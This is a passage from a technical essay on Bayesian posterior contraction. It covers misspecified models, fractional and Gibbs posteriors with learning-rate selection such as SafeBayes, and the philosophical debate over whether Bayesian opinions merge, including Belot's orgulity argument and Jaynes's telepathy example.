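for any fixed η > 0, once t is large enough. But $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks to zero, so it eventually falls below η, and from then on the bound grows instead of shrinking. One can't let η shrink as well, because the proof gives no control over how long each smaller η takes to apply.

The theorem on forecasts also has a counterexample, which Mildner sketches. The theorem bounds the eventual squared distance between the posterior's forecast and the true one by h(Θ). The counterexample is a model with a single hypothesis that forecasts perfectly except at observations 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where it is badly off. By observation 1,024 it has made only 11 bad forecasts, so its divergence per observation tends to zero and h(Θ) is zero. The theorem would then require the distance to tend to zero, but the bad forecasts never stop. Averaging the divergences over time repairs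 the theorem, provided that the posterior concentrates as it should.

It is not known whether the remaining theorems are false or just unproved. Mildner suspects that their assumptions are too weak, and as of November 2026 knew of no published correction. Mildner's own theorems still support the general picture. They cover dependent data, wrong models and cases where no hypothesis attains the lowest rate, and they include the missing condition on prior mass.

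### Models whose error shrinks as data arrive

In some problems the model is wrong because the right one takes too much computation. A physicist may want to recover the initial state of a fluid from noisy measurements of its later motion. The forward map, which turns an initial state into predicted measurements, requires solving a differential equation, which in practice a computer solves approximately. The noise level is often an estimate too. In *Posterior Contraction under Misspecification and Heteroscedasticity in Non-Linear Inverse Problems*, Seizilles and Siebel (2026) ask how good these approximations must be for the posterior to concentrate on the true state, not just on the KL-closest one.

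The earlier theory is hard to apply here. As Seizilles and Siebel point out, models of this kind are not convex, and the testing distances of Kleijn and van der Vaart don't translate directly into a statement about the fluid. Their own theorem has the approximation improve with the sample size. With the exact likelihood and a suitable Gaussian prior, the predicted measurements contract to the true ones at the rate

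$$\delta_N=N^{-(\alpha+\kappa)/(2\alpha+2\kappa+d)}$$

where N is the number of measurements, α the smoothness associated with the prior, κ a measure of how much the forward map smooths its input, and d the dimension of the space. The approximate posterior achieves the same rate if the largest error in the forward map is at most a small multiple of $\delta_N^2$, and so is the relative error in the noise variances.

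An error of size $e$ in every predicted measurement can shift the log-likelihood by order $Ne$. The data distinguish hypotheses at distance $\delta_N$ by only about $N\delta_N^2$ nats, so an error larger than about $\delta_N^2$ could outweigh that evidence.

To meet this requirement with d = 2 and α + κ = 3, the forward map has to be accurate to about 0.001 for 10,000 measurements, where $\delta_N$ is 0.03, ignoring constants. For a million measurements, the permitted error is about 30 times smaller. Someone who collects more data without improving the solver will eventually learn more about the solver's errors than about the fluid. If the errors shrink more slowly than the theorem requires, Seizilles and Siebel show that the posterior can still contract, but at a rate of about ln N times the square root of the larger error.

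Examples include a reaction–diffusion equation with misjudged noise, and the Navier–Stokes equations with the wrong viscosity or a simplified equation of motion. Overestimating the noise is safer than underestimating it. If the assumed variances are all too high, their relative error can tend to zero at any speed, because each measurement then has less weight in the likelihood.

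## Fractional and Gibbs posteriors

When a model is wrong, its likelihood can give the data too much weight. A fractional posterior reduces that weight by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, called the learning rate, before applying Bayes' theorem:

$$\Pi_\eta(B\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)=\frac{\int_B\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i)^\eta\,d\Pi(P)}{\int\prod_{i=1}^n p(X_i)^\eta\,d\Pi(P)}$$

With η = 1 this is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 it never moves from the prior.

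For a coin with a Beta(a, b) prior, s heads in n tosses give the posterior Beta(a + ηs, b + η(n − s)), so n tosses count as only ηn. If the coin is fair, the prior is Beta(90, 10) and η is ½, the bias of the posterior mean takes 1,400 tosses to fall to 0.05, instead of the 700 needed when η = 1. Ordinary Bayes with a Beta(180, 20) prior would give the same posterior mean at every sample size, because setting η to ½ doubles the prior's weight relative to the data. In general, that weight grows by a factor of 1/η. The log-odds rule changes in the same way, so with η = ½, overturning a one-in-a-million prior on the 0.6 coin takes 1,372 tosses instead of 686.

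A lower learning rate therefore increases the number of observations needed to overcome a poor prior, but it protects against false hypotheses that fit by luck and against some of the harm from a wrong model. In the earlier example, where the data are normal with standard deviation 2 and the model assumes 1, setting η = ¼ gives the posterior the right width. It also gives a normal prior with standard deviation 0.1 the correct weight, equivalent to 400 observations.

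### Contraction from prior mass alone

An ordinary likelihood ratio is hard to control because its average under the truth can stay at 1 however many observations arrive. That is why the theorem of Ghosal and colleagues needs tests. Raising the ratio to a power η below 1 makes its average shrink:

$$E_0\Big[\prod_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac{p(X_i)}{p_0(X_i)}\Big)^\eta\Big]=e^{-(1-\eta)\,n\,D_\eta(P,P_0)}$$

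Here $D_\eta$ is the Rényi divergence of order η, which is positive for every false hypothesis. At η = ½ it is at least the squared Hellinger distance. For a fair-coin hypothesis when the true bias is 0.6, this average after 1,000 tosses is about 0.006 with η = ½, 0.16 with η = 0.9, and still exactly 1 with η = 1.

*Bayesian fractional posteriors* (Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang, 2016) uses this to prove contraction without tests, sieves or entropy conditions. Let U be the set of hypotheses whose $D_\eta$ is at least r. The expected numerator over U is at most $e^{-(1-\eta)nr}$, however many hypotheses U contains, because the prior mass of U is at most 1.

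The denominator has the same lower bound as before, except that η multiplies the loss of likelihood. With high probability it is at least $\Pi(B(\varepsilon))\,e^{-2\eta n\varepsilon^2}$. If the prior mass near the truth is at least $e^{-n\varepsilon^2}$ and nε² grows without limit, the posterior probability of U goes to zero whenever r is a fixed multiple of ε² larger than

$$\frac{1+2\eta}{1-\eta}\,\varepsilon^2$$

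In the random-number example with 2,000 cells, the truth has a posterior probability of about 55 per cent after 30 observations under ordinary Bayes. Setting η = ½ reduces the surviving rivals' likelihood advantage from $2^{30}$ to $2^{15}$, which raises the truth's posterior probability above 99.99 per cent.

Dropping the entropy condition helps with models whose entropy is hard to calculate, such as regression in which the curve must be convex. Dropping the sieve allows priors that existing theorems for the ordinary posterior rule out, such as heavy-tailed priors on the width of a mixture's components.

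Bhattacharya and colleagues also derive a bound in which the prior's deficit appears directly. It comes from a PAC-Bayes inequality, which limits a posterior's average error by its fit to the data plus the cost of moving away from the prior. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) explains that the prior mass condition is what keeps such bounds small. For any A above 1, with probability at least $1-2/((A-1)^2n\varepsilon^2)$,

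$$\int D_\eta(P,P_0)\,d\Pi_\eta(P\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)\le\frac{A\eta}{1-\eta}\,\varepsilon^2+\frac{1}{(1-\eta)n}\ln\frac{1}{\Pi(B(\varepsilon))}$$

For Mildner's coin with m = 3, the deficit at accuracy 0.05 is 7,942 nats. After 1.6 million tosses with η = ½ and A = 1.1, the bound on the posterior's root-mean-square distance from the true bias is about 0.145. The posterior's peaks are about 0.062 from the true bias, so the bound is loose by a little more than a factor of two.

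### What happens as η approaches one

The multiple of ε² in the contraction bound is 4 at η = ½, 28 at η = 0.9 and 298 at η = 0.99, and it grows without bound as η approaches 1. For a coin, this growth is only a weakness of the proof, because the ordinary posterior behaves well and Bhattacharya and colleagues show that, for any fixed sample size, the fractional posterior converges to the ordinary one as η approaches 1.

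In Barron's overfitting example, every jagged density that n observations have not ruled out has a likelihood $2^n$ times that of the true density, so a learning rate of η divides the jagged half's contribution by $2^{(1-\eta)n}$. After 100 observations that favour neither direction of tilt, the odds are at least 7 million to 1 for the jagged half with η = 1, but typically more than 100 million to 1 for the smooth half with η = ½. With η = 0.9 the smooth half becomes more probable than the jagged half only after about 650 observations, and with η = 0.99 only after about 81,000.

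The smooth densities that receive most of the posterior mass have a KL divergence from the truth near 1/√(ηn), so the posterior approaches the truth at the rate $n^{-1/4}$. Bhattacharya and colleagues give a faster rate of $n^{-1/3}$, but that rate would need a prior mass of about $e^{-1/\varepsilon}$ within KL divergence ε² of the truth, and Barron's prior has only about $e^{-1/\varepsilon^2}$ there.

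### A regression that ordinary Bayes overfits

Barron's model contains the true distribution, but Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found similar overfitting in an ordinary regression model that is wrong only about the noise. The model allows the response to depend on up to 50 independent, normally distributed variables, but it depends on only four, each with coefficient 0.1. Each data point has a 50% chance of being "easy", with every variable and the response exactly zero. The other points have normal noise with variance 1/20.

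The model assumes the same noise variance everywhere. Its closest member to the true distribution in KL divergence has the correct four coefficients and a variance of 1/40, so the model contains the right regression line. The prior on the number of variables has a heavy tail but still gives small numbers substantial weight, and the coefficients have normal priors centred at zero. For comparison, Grünwald and van Ommen also generated data with no easy points and a noise variance of 1/40 throughout, which makes the model correct.

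Ordinary Bayes did very well when the model was correct. When it was wrong, the posterior moved to models with too many variables, predicted badly and underestimated its errors. In a longer technical report with the same title, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found that the squared prediction error, averaged over time, was about three times the best achievable value until n = 100. The posterior eventually recovered, but this took many more observations with 100 candidate variables than with 50. When the model was correct, the extra variables made almost no difference.

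The cause is that the average of the hypotheses can make forecasts that no single hypothesis can. Each hypothesis has a constant variance, but averaging over many uncertain coefficients gives a large variance at ordinary points and a small one at the easy points, where the coefficients have no effect. The average therefore has a lower log loss than the KL-closest hypothesis, even though the hypotheses in it have poor regression lines. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression. In one run, the total log loss of the average was more than 30 nats below that of the best hypothesis after about 90 observations. If the prior and model were right, the chance of beating a hypothesis drawn from the prior by that much would be below $e^{-30}$.

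A small enough η prevents this. The argument uses the function $p_0\,(p/p^*)^\eta$, where $P^*$ is the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence. If its total mass is at most 1 for every hypothesis P, these functions can serve as the densities of a new model, with any missing mass assigned to an outcome that never occurs. The new model contains the truth, because P = P* gives $p_0$. Its ordinary posterior is the fractional posterior of the old model, so theorems for correct models apply. In this experiment, if the variance were fixed at 1/40, the condition on total mass would hold for every η up to ½. Grünwald and van Ommen note that convergence is slower by a constant factor of about 1/η.

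### How SafeBayes chooses η

The largest safe η depends on the unknown truth, so Grünwald and van Ommen estimate it with a method called SafeBayes. For each η on a grid from 1 down to $2^{-8}$, SafeBayes goes through the data in order. It computes the fractional posterior from the first i − 1 observations, then the log loss of each hypothesis on observation i, and averages those losses over the posterior. The chosen η has the smallest total:

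$$\sum_{i=1}^n E_{P\sim\Pi_\eta(\cdot\mid X_1,\dots,X_{i-1})}\big[-\ln p(X_i)\big]$$

SafeBayes chooses η by scoring the hypotheses separately, so a posterior spread over bad hypotheses scores poorly even if their averaged forecast is good. Choosing η by the marginal likelihood would score the averaged forecast, which rewards hypercompression and leads to an η near 1.

In a simpler version of the experiment with polynomial curves and 100 points, SafeBayes chose an η of about 0.4 and avoided the overfitting. In the main experiment it needed about twice as many observations as with a correct model, which is reasonable when half of them carry almost no information. A 2012 theorem by Grünwald guarantees convergence only for the average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far, and only if the ratios between the model's densities are bounded, which they aren't in normal regression.

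Grünwald and van Ommen admit that they chose the data to cause problems, and the effect shrinks if the easy points also have some noise. But they cite work by Rianne de Heide that found the same overfitting in real data, on temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London.

### Calibration, width and prediction

*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) explains that ordinary Bayes doesn't have to choose η because a probability model fixes the scale of its own log-likelihood. SafeBayes is one of many rules for choosing η. Some rules match the posterior's spread to the variation in an estimate across repeated samples, and others adjust η until credible sets have the right coverage. *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (2026) and *Learning Rate Selection for Generalized Posteriors via Infinitesimal-Jackknife Variance Matching* (2026) each propose another. *Bayesian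 inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) learns η from held-out data, but finds that two ways of combining the same held-out observations behave differently even when there are many observations.

The choice of η directly affects credible intervals. In a correctly specified regular model, η = ½ makes them about 41 per cent too wide, so a nominal 95 per cent interval covers the truth about 99.4 per cent of the time. *Calibration-Free Robust Bayesian Inference for Discrete Unnormalized Models* (2026) multiplied a calibrated learning rate by factors from ¼ to 4. The lower rates gave wide, conservative intervals, while the higher rates gave intervals that covered the truth much too rarely.

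When a model has several parameters, there may be no single η that is right for all of them. Suppose a model assumes a standard deviation of 1 for two kinds of measurement whose real standard deviations are 2 and ½. The interval for the first mean has the right width when η = ¼, and the interval for the second when η = 4. Using ¼ for both makes the second interval four times too wide. *Location–Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors* (2025) shows that a single η can match the whole covariance matrix only if J is proportional to V in the sandwich formula. It proposes shifting and rescaling draws from the posterior instead, which in large samples gives the same answer for any η.

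Lowering η can correct a posterior's intervals without improving its forecasts much. Suppose 100 observations are normal with standard deviation 2, but the model assumes 1 and has a flat prior on the mean. Lowering η from 1 to ¼ corrects the interval for the mean, but the expected log loss of the next forecast only falls from 2.92 to 2.88 nats. Forecasting with the true distribution would give an expected loss of 2.11. The loss stays high because every hypothesis in the model has the wrong standard deviation, and changing η only reweights them.

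Grünwald and van Ommen also tested SafeBayes on a correct model that always included all 50 variables. When they drew the true coefficients from the prior, SafeBayes usually chose a learning rate of ½ or ¼ and predicted about as well as ordinary Bayes. It predicted much better than ordinary Bayes when the true coefficients were far smaller than was typical under the prior. That prior was centred in nearly the right place but was too wide, so giving it more weight helped. Giving more weight to a confident prior in the wrong place, such as a Beta(90, 10) prior for a fair coin, would do harm.

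Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge in their supplementary material that neither fractional posteriors nor SafeBayes can handle every problem caused by a wrong model. One limit is that η doesn't change which hypothesis is closest to the true distribution in KL divergence. If that hypothesis answers the question of interest poorly, a different likelihood is needed.

### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

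A Gibbs posterior uses a loss function in place of the negative log-likelihood. If ℓ(θ, x) is the loss of parameter value θ on observation x, the posterior density is proportional to

$$w(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta,X_i)\Big)$$

where w is the prior density. Taking ℓ to be the negative log-likelihood gives back the fractional posterior. The absolute error |x − θ| makes the posterior concentrate on the median, and other losses target other quantiles, so the user needn't specify a distribution for the data.

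The log-odds rule for overcoming a poor prior still applies, with excess loss in place of KL divergence. Suppose the bus passenger, whose waits are uniform between 0 and 20 minutes, considers only medians of 10 and 14 minutes and gives the true value, 10, a prior probability of one in a million. The average absolute error is 0.8 minutes larger for 14 than for 10, so the two values reach equal posterior probability after about 13.8/(0.8η) waits, or 17 if η is 1.

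But if the passenger records the waits in seconds and keeps η at 1, every loss is 60 times larger. The first wait then makes the passenger almost certain of one value, and about 40 per cent of the time that value is wrong. A loss has no natural scale, so the user has to choose η. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) describes the same problem for quantiles, where the posterior peaks in the right place for any η but its intervals can be too narrow or too wide.

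### Mildner's general theorem

Most earlier theory for Gibbs posteriors assumed that the observations are independent, that the loss is a sum over them, and that the model contains the best hypothesis. Mildner drops all three assumptions and lets the loss be any function of the whole sample. η can also change with the sample size n, provided ηn grows faster than ln n.

Let h(P) be the long-run average loss of hypothesis P in excess of the true distribution's loss, and let h* be the lowest value that the prior supports. No hypothesis has to attain h*, and in Shalizi's example of even-length blocks none does. Instead of measuring distance from a best hypothesis, Mildner asks when the posterior concentrates on

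$$\{P:\ h(P)<h^*+M\varepsilon_n^2\}$$

for a large enough constant M. The theorem shows that it does, with probability one, if the prior mass of nearly optimal hypotheses is at least $e^{-b\eta n\varepsilon_n^2}$ for some constant b and two further conditions hold. The losses of those good hypotheses, averaged over the prior, mustn't run far above their expected values. And outside a region of exponentially small prior mass, few bad hypotheses may look much better than their long-run losses. At this level of generality, prior mass alone isn't enough, even for a fractional posterior.

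Mildner illustrates the theorem with a Dirichlet prior on whole distributions. The loss, which is the Wasserstein distance between a hypothesis and the observed distribution of the data, is not a sum over observations. For data in d dimensions, the deficit at Wasserstein distance δ is of order $\delta^{-d}$, apart from a logarithm. Here the excess loss is itself a distance, so the working rule is to set ηnδ equal to the deficit, which gives an error of about $(\eta n)^{-1/(d+1)}$. Halving the error takes about 4 times the data in one dimension and 16 times in three, as long as the observed distribution converges at least as fast as the error shrinks.

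Fractional posteriors also still need enough prior mass on nearly optimal hypotheses, because Mildner's necessary condition for ordinary posteriors applies to them with ηn in place of n. A shrinking set of such hypotheses loses all its posterior probability if its prior mass falls as fast as $e^{-\gamma\eta n}$ for some γ above h*. A lower learning rate η makes this failure easier to trigger because it raises $e^{-\gamma\eta n}$, so the prior mass can fall below it sooner.

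## What the convergence theorems show about rational belief

A common complaint about Bayesian reasoning is that people may start from different priors and so reach different conclusions from the same data. The usual answer is that the choice of prior matters little, because evidence leads reasonable people to agree. Leonard Savage gave this answer in a lecture printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). He thought that whatever objectivity science has comes from the fact that differing opinions tend to converge as evidence accumulates.

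### Stable estimation

Savage gives the example of someone who is holding a potato and has only a vague opinion of its weight. Savage's argument needs only two facts about that opinion. The prior density varies by at most a few per cent over any 10-gram interval between 100 and 300 grams, and the density at any weight is at most about 1,000 times its smallest value in that range.

A balance whose error has a standard deviation of 1 gram then reads 174.3 grams. The prior is nearly constant within 5 grams of the reading, so it cancels from Bayes' theorem. Weights outside that range have less than a millionth of the total likelihood, so they would get less than a thousandth of the posterior probability even if the prior density there were 1,000 times higher. The posterior is therefore close to normal, with mean 174.3 grams and standard deviation 1 gram, whatever the rest of the prior looks like.

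Savage called this precise measurement, and later stable estimation in a 1963 paper with Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman. It applies to the data in hand instead of an infinite limit, and people can check whether their own priors meet the conditions. Someone who weighed a potato yesterday and thinks today's is probably the same one has a sharply peaked prior, which does not meet them. The Beta(90, 10) prior has a similar problem if the coin is fair. It takes about 2.6 million tosses for the posterior to become so narrow that the prior density near 0.5 changes by only 5 per cent over one posterior standard deviation.

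Two posteriors can be close and still lead to different decisions, as Kadane and Chuang showed in *Stable Decision Problems* (1976). Moving one millionth of the probability to a value of one million hardly changes the distribution, but it raises the mean by about 1. Under squared error loss, someone who still reports the old mean has an expected loss about 1 higher than necessary. This can't happen when the loss is bounded and continuous.

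### Merging of opinions

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem that asks much less of the prior but gives only a limit. Let P and Q be the probabilities that two people give to events in an endless sequence of observations. The condition is that P gives positive probability to every event that Q does. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a teaching page for economists, measures their disagreement after n observations by the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event:

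$$d_n=\sup_A\big|P(A\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)-Q(A\mid X_1,\dots,X_n)\big|$$

By the theorem, $d_n$ tends to zero with probability one under Q. If the two people give probability zero to the same events, both are certain that they will come to agree.

The proof follows the likelihood ratio $Z_n$, which is the probability Q gave to the data so far divided by the probability P gave to them. Under P it is a martingale, and it converges to a limit Z. The disagreement can be written as

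$$d_n=\frac{E_P\big[\,|Z-Z_n|\;\big|\;X_1,\dots,X_n\big]}{2Z_n}$$

The numerator goes to zero because the data eventually determine Z, while the denominator stays away from zero because Z is positive with probability 1 under Q.

In QuantEcon's example, a sceptic has a Beta(1, 8) prior on a coin's probability of heads and an optimist has a Beta(8, 1) prior, so their first forecasts of heads are 11 and 89 per cent. After 600 tosses of a coin that lands heads 65 per cent of the time, their forecasts for the next toss differ by about one percentage point. But $d_n$ is still 0.23, because it also covers events such as the long-run proportion of heads exceeding a value between their two estimates. For this coin $d_n$ averages about 5.85/√n, so it takes about 340,000 tosses to fall to 0.01.

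Agreement doesn't guarantee truth. Two bus passengers who both assume that waiting times are exponentially distributed will come to agree with each other even if the buses run every 20 minutes, which makes their shared assumption false.

The theorem's condition is also harder to meet for a curve than for a coin. Two people might give a curve the same independent normal coefficients, except that one makes every coefficient 1 per cent larger. Each prior then gives probability zero to the other's typical curves, as in the earlier example with doubled coefficients. If the data are noisy but would eventually reveal the curve, $d_n$ stays at 1, although both people may still learn the curve and make nearly identical forecasts for the next observation.

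Two people with nearly identical priors can disagree more as they see more data. Suppose one person has a uniform prior on a coin's bias, and another moves one thousandth of that prior's probability onto a bias of exactly 0.5, so $d_n$ starts at 0.001. If exactly half the tosses are heads, the second person's probability that the coin is exactly fair is about 3 per cent after 2,000 tosses and 53 per cent after 2 million, while the first person's stays at zero. More generally, Gustafson and Wasserman found that, by one measure, the posterior's sensitivity to small changes in the prior typically grows like $n^{k/2}$, where k is the number of parameters.

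### No date of arrival

The merging theorem gives no bound on how long people will take to agree, and no single sample size would be enough for everyone. After 1,000 tosses of the 0.6 coin, anyone whose prior probability for the true hypothesis was below about 1 in 500 million will typically still favour the fair coin. A larger sample would convince that person, but not someone whose prior for the true hypothesis was small enough.

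Savage himself said that the convergence is not uniform, so a large body of evidence still leaves room for very different opinions. He made this point against the statistician R. A. Fisher, who had argued that if large samples make the prior unimportant, it should be possible to draw valid conclusions from the data alone.

Hawthorne's theorem gives sample sizes for the likelihood ratio to reach a given value, and these don't depend on anyone's prior. But the ratio needed to reach a given posterior probability still depends on the prior odds.

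### Belot's charge of arrogance

Doob's theorem and related results imply that Bayesians are certain that they will reach the truth whenever an endless sequence of data would settle the question. Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that this requires a kind of arrogance of them ("orgulity" is an old word for pride).

Suppose a machine prints an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and someone wants to know whether the 1s will ever stop. No finite amount of data can answer this. Belot sets a low standard for success. If the 1s do stop, the person's probability that they will stop must eventually stay at one half or above, and if they don't, it must eventually stay below one half. He calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the data so far, some continuations would bring this probability to one half or above and others would bring it below.

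For example, someone might give probability 1/2 to the digits being random forever, like tosses of a fair coin, and 1/2 to their being random up to position N and 0 after that, where N is 0 with probability 1/2, 1 with probability 1/4, and so on. If the last 1 so far was at position m, then at position 2m + 1 this person starts to think it more likely that the randomness stops than that it continues forever.

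If the machine prints 1s only at positions 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the person's opinion about whether the 1s will stop swings back and forth forever. Just before position 100, the person gives odds of about $4\times10^{23}$ to 1 that they will stop. After the 1 at position 100, the odds are about $10^{30}$ to 1 that they won't.

Belot proves that the sequences on which an open-minded person succeeds form a meagre set, so in the topological sense the person fails on typical sequences. This can be shown with a game in which two players take turns adding a finite string of digits to a sequence. Whatever the first player writes, the second can add digits that push the person's probability above one half and then more that push it below. By doing this on every turn, the second player produces a sequence on which the person fails, and a set of sequences that the second player can always avoid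 is meagre. Every prior, including a closed-minded one, fails on infinitely many sequences, and whatever string of digits we choose, some of these sequences begin with it.

Belot accepts that non-Bayesian methods also fail on this problem, but he objects that the Bayesian has to be certain of success. The person in the example can work out which sequences would make them fail, but their prior gives all those sequences together a probability of zero. They can't coherently keep that prior and also think there is some chance that it will fail in the long run.

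Belot considers two defences. One is to dismiss the troublesome sequences as sceptical fantasies that nobody has to take seriously. He replies that they are ordinary hypotheses here, since the data would eventually refute every sequence but the true one. The other is to forbid open-minded priors. Belot responds with the example of a physical system that is probably chaotic but might be periodic in some very complicated way. He finds it implausible that rationality requires a person to think some finite body of evidence could settle the question, regardless of any later evidence.

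### Replies to Belot

Some replies question whether topological typicality matters. In a topologically typical sequence, the proportion of 1s keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1. Jessi Cisewski and colleagues argued in 2018 that requiring priors to respect typicality would therefore force people into extreme, immodest opinions about long-run frequencies before they see any data.

Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart reply in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019) that Belot needs no such requirement. On their reading, he objects only that Bayesians are not allowed to assign failure a positive probability. That objection does not depend on topological typicality being a good guide to what will happen.

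Simon Huttegger replied in 2015 that real learning uses a finite number of observations, however large, and that a Bayesian is never certain of success after a finite number. For example, the person watching the machine initially assigns a probability of about 1 in 1,750 to being on the wrong side of one half after 20 digits. Nobody has to act on an infinite sequence, so this reply removes much of the practical worry, though it leaves the certainty about the infinite limit in place.

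Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the certainty comes from countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of separate possibilities must add up to the probability that one of them is true. Under this rule, anyone who thinks the 1s might stop must be 99 per cent sure that, if they stop, they will do so by some particular position. In the example that is position 6, which is why 1s after that count so heavily against stopping.

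Without countable additivity, the person can assign probability zero to every whole-number value of N. Any finite string of digits is then equally probable whether or not the 1s will stop, so the probability that the 1s will stop stays at one half forever. The person knows from the start that they will never find out whether the 1s will stop. Nielsen and Stewart extend Elga's idea to answer what they consider the best version of Belot's argument.

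The drawback of this kind of modesty, shown in *Deceptive Credences* (2020), is that the proposals of Elga and of Nielsen and Stewart support probabilities that can converge to certainty in a false hypothesis. For example, suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a whole number was picked by method A, which gives the number n probability $2^{-n}$, or by method B, which gives each number probability zero. Any number they observe has positive probability under A and zero probability under B, so they become certain of A. If the method was B, a single observation makes them certain of the wrong method, and they could have predicted this.

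A modest person might doubt that data can show that a universal law exists, or that data can identify the law if there is one. In 2018, Luciano Pomatto and Alvaro Sandroni separated these two doubts and worked out which axioms for probability correspond to each, and how those axioms relate to countable additivity.

Brian Weatherson argued in 2015 that Belot's argument works against people with a single prior but not so clearly against people whose opinions are represented by a set of priors. One prior in the set might give positive probability to a sequence that would defeat another, such as one with 1s at positions 1, 10, 100 and so on. The person then need not be certain that any particular one of their priors will succeed.

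*Pride and Probability* (2024) identifies several classes of questions for which Bayesian convergence is topologically typical. A simple example is whether the machine will ever print a 1. The first 1 settles the question, so only the sequence of all 0s leaves it open. But the paper shows that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which convergence is atypical.

### When shared data drive people apart

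The same data can also push two people further apart when both reason correctly. The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave an example in *Queer uses for probability theory*, a chapter of a book published in 2003. The section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* describes a telepathy experiment in which Mrs Stewart made 37,100 guesses and got 25.36 per cent right, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

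The guesses provided an average of about 0.0085 nats of evidence each against chance, or 314 nats in total. If chance and telepathy were the only hypotheses, this would overturn a prior for telepathy of one in $10^{100}$. But Jaynes was not persuaded, because deception or error could also explain the results, and he initially thought those more probable than telepathy.

Suppose a doubter and a believer both give deception a prior of one in a thousand. The doubter gives telepathy one chance in a billion and the believer gives it one in ten. For simplicity, let both hypotheses predict a success rate of 25.36 per cent. Before the experiment, their probabilities for telepathy differ by 10 percentage points. Afterwards the believer is 99 per cent sure of telepathy and the doubter is almost certain of deception, so the gap is 99 points.

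Once the data have ruled out everything that predicts different results, the posterior probability of a true hypothesis with prior w is

$$\frac{w}{w+v}$$

where v is the total prior probability of the rivals that predict the same data. The table shows how little w matters on its own.

| Prior for telepathy | Prior for deception | Telepathy after 37,100 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 99% |
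| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion | 99.9% |

More guesses under the same conditions wouldn't change these figures, because the KL divergence between the telepathy and deception hypotheses is zero. The doubter would still favour deception by more than 5,000 to 1 even if the deception hypothesis made every success rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely and the telepathy hypothesis predicted exactly 25.36 per cent. The log likelihood of deception would then be only about 5 nats lower than that of telepathy.

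This is consistent with the merging theorem, which covers only predictions of future observations. The doubter and the believer agree that Mrs Stewart will keep getting about a quarter of her guesses right. To agree on the reason, they need an experiment in which the two hypotheses predict different results.

If telepathy is real and better controls would cut a cheat's success rate to 20 per cent, the doubter would reach even odds on telepathy after about 1,600 more guesses. But this works only if the doubter trusts the controls. If the doubter gives a probability of one in 100,000 to a form of cheating that the new controls can't stop, their probability for telepathy can't rise above about one in 10,000, however many guesses follow.

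### What contraction rates add

The merging theorem gives each person a guarantee by the standards of their own beliefs. A contraction theorem takes a possible truth and gives the number of observations that someone with a particular prior would need in that case. In the machine example, if the last 1 is at position m, the person settles on the right answer at position 2m + 1. If the 1s come at positions 1, 10, 100 and so on, no number of digits is enough for the person to settle on the right answer. The person can work this out before the machine starts, even though their prior gives that sequence probability zero.

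These sample sizes also put an upper limit on how many observations two people need before they agree. Once both have nearly all their posterior probability within ε of the truth, their estimates are at most about 2ε apart.

People can reach this kind of agreement long before their opinions merge in Blackwell and Dubins's sense. If the coin's bias is 0.65, the bias in the optimist's estimate never exceeds one standard error, and the bias in the sceptic's estimate falls below one standard error after about 85 tosses. At that point $d_n$ is typically still above one half.

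Which prior is poorer depends on the coin's true bias. On the 0.65 coin, the sceptic's total log loss ends up about 4.3 nats higher than the optimist's, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their prior densities at 0.65. On a coin with bias 0.35, the optimist's loss is higher.

For curves, the difference between two people can last much longer. Suppose both study the earlier curve with coefficients $i^{-5/2}$, one using the matched prior of smoothness 2 and the other using the prior of smoothness 5. After a million observations, the first person's posterior is typically about 0.006 from the true curve and the second's about 0.04.
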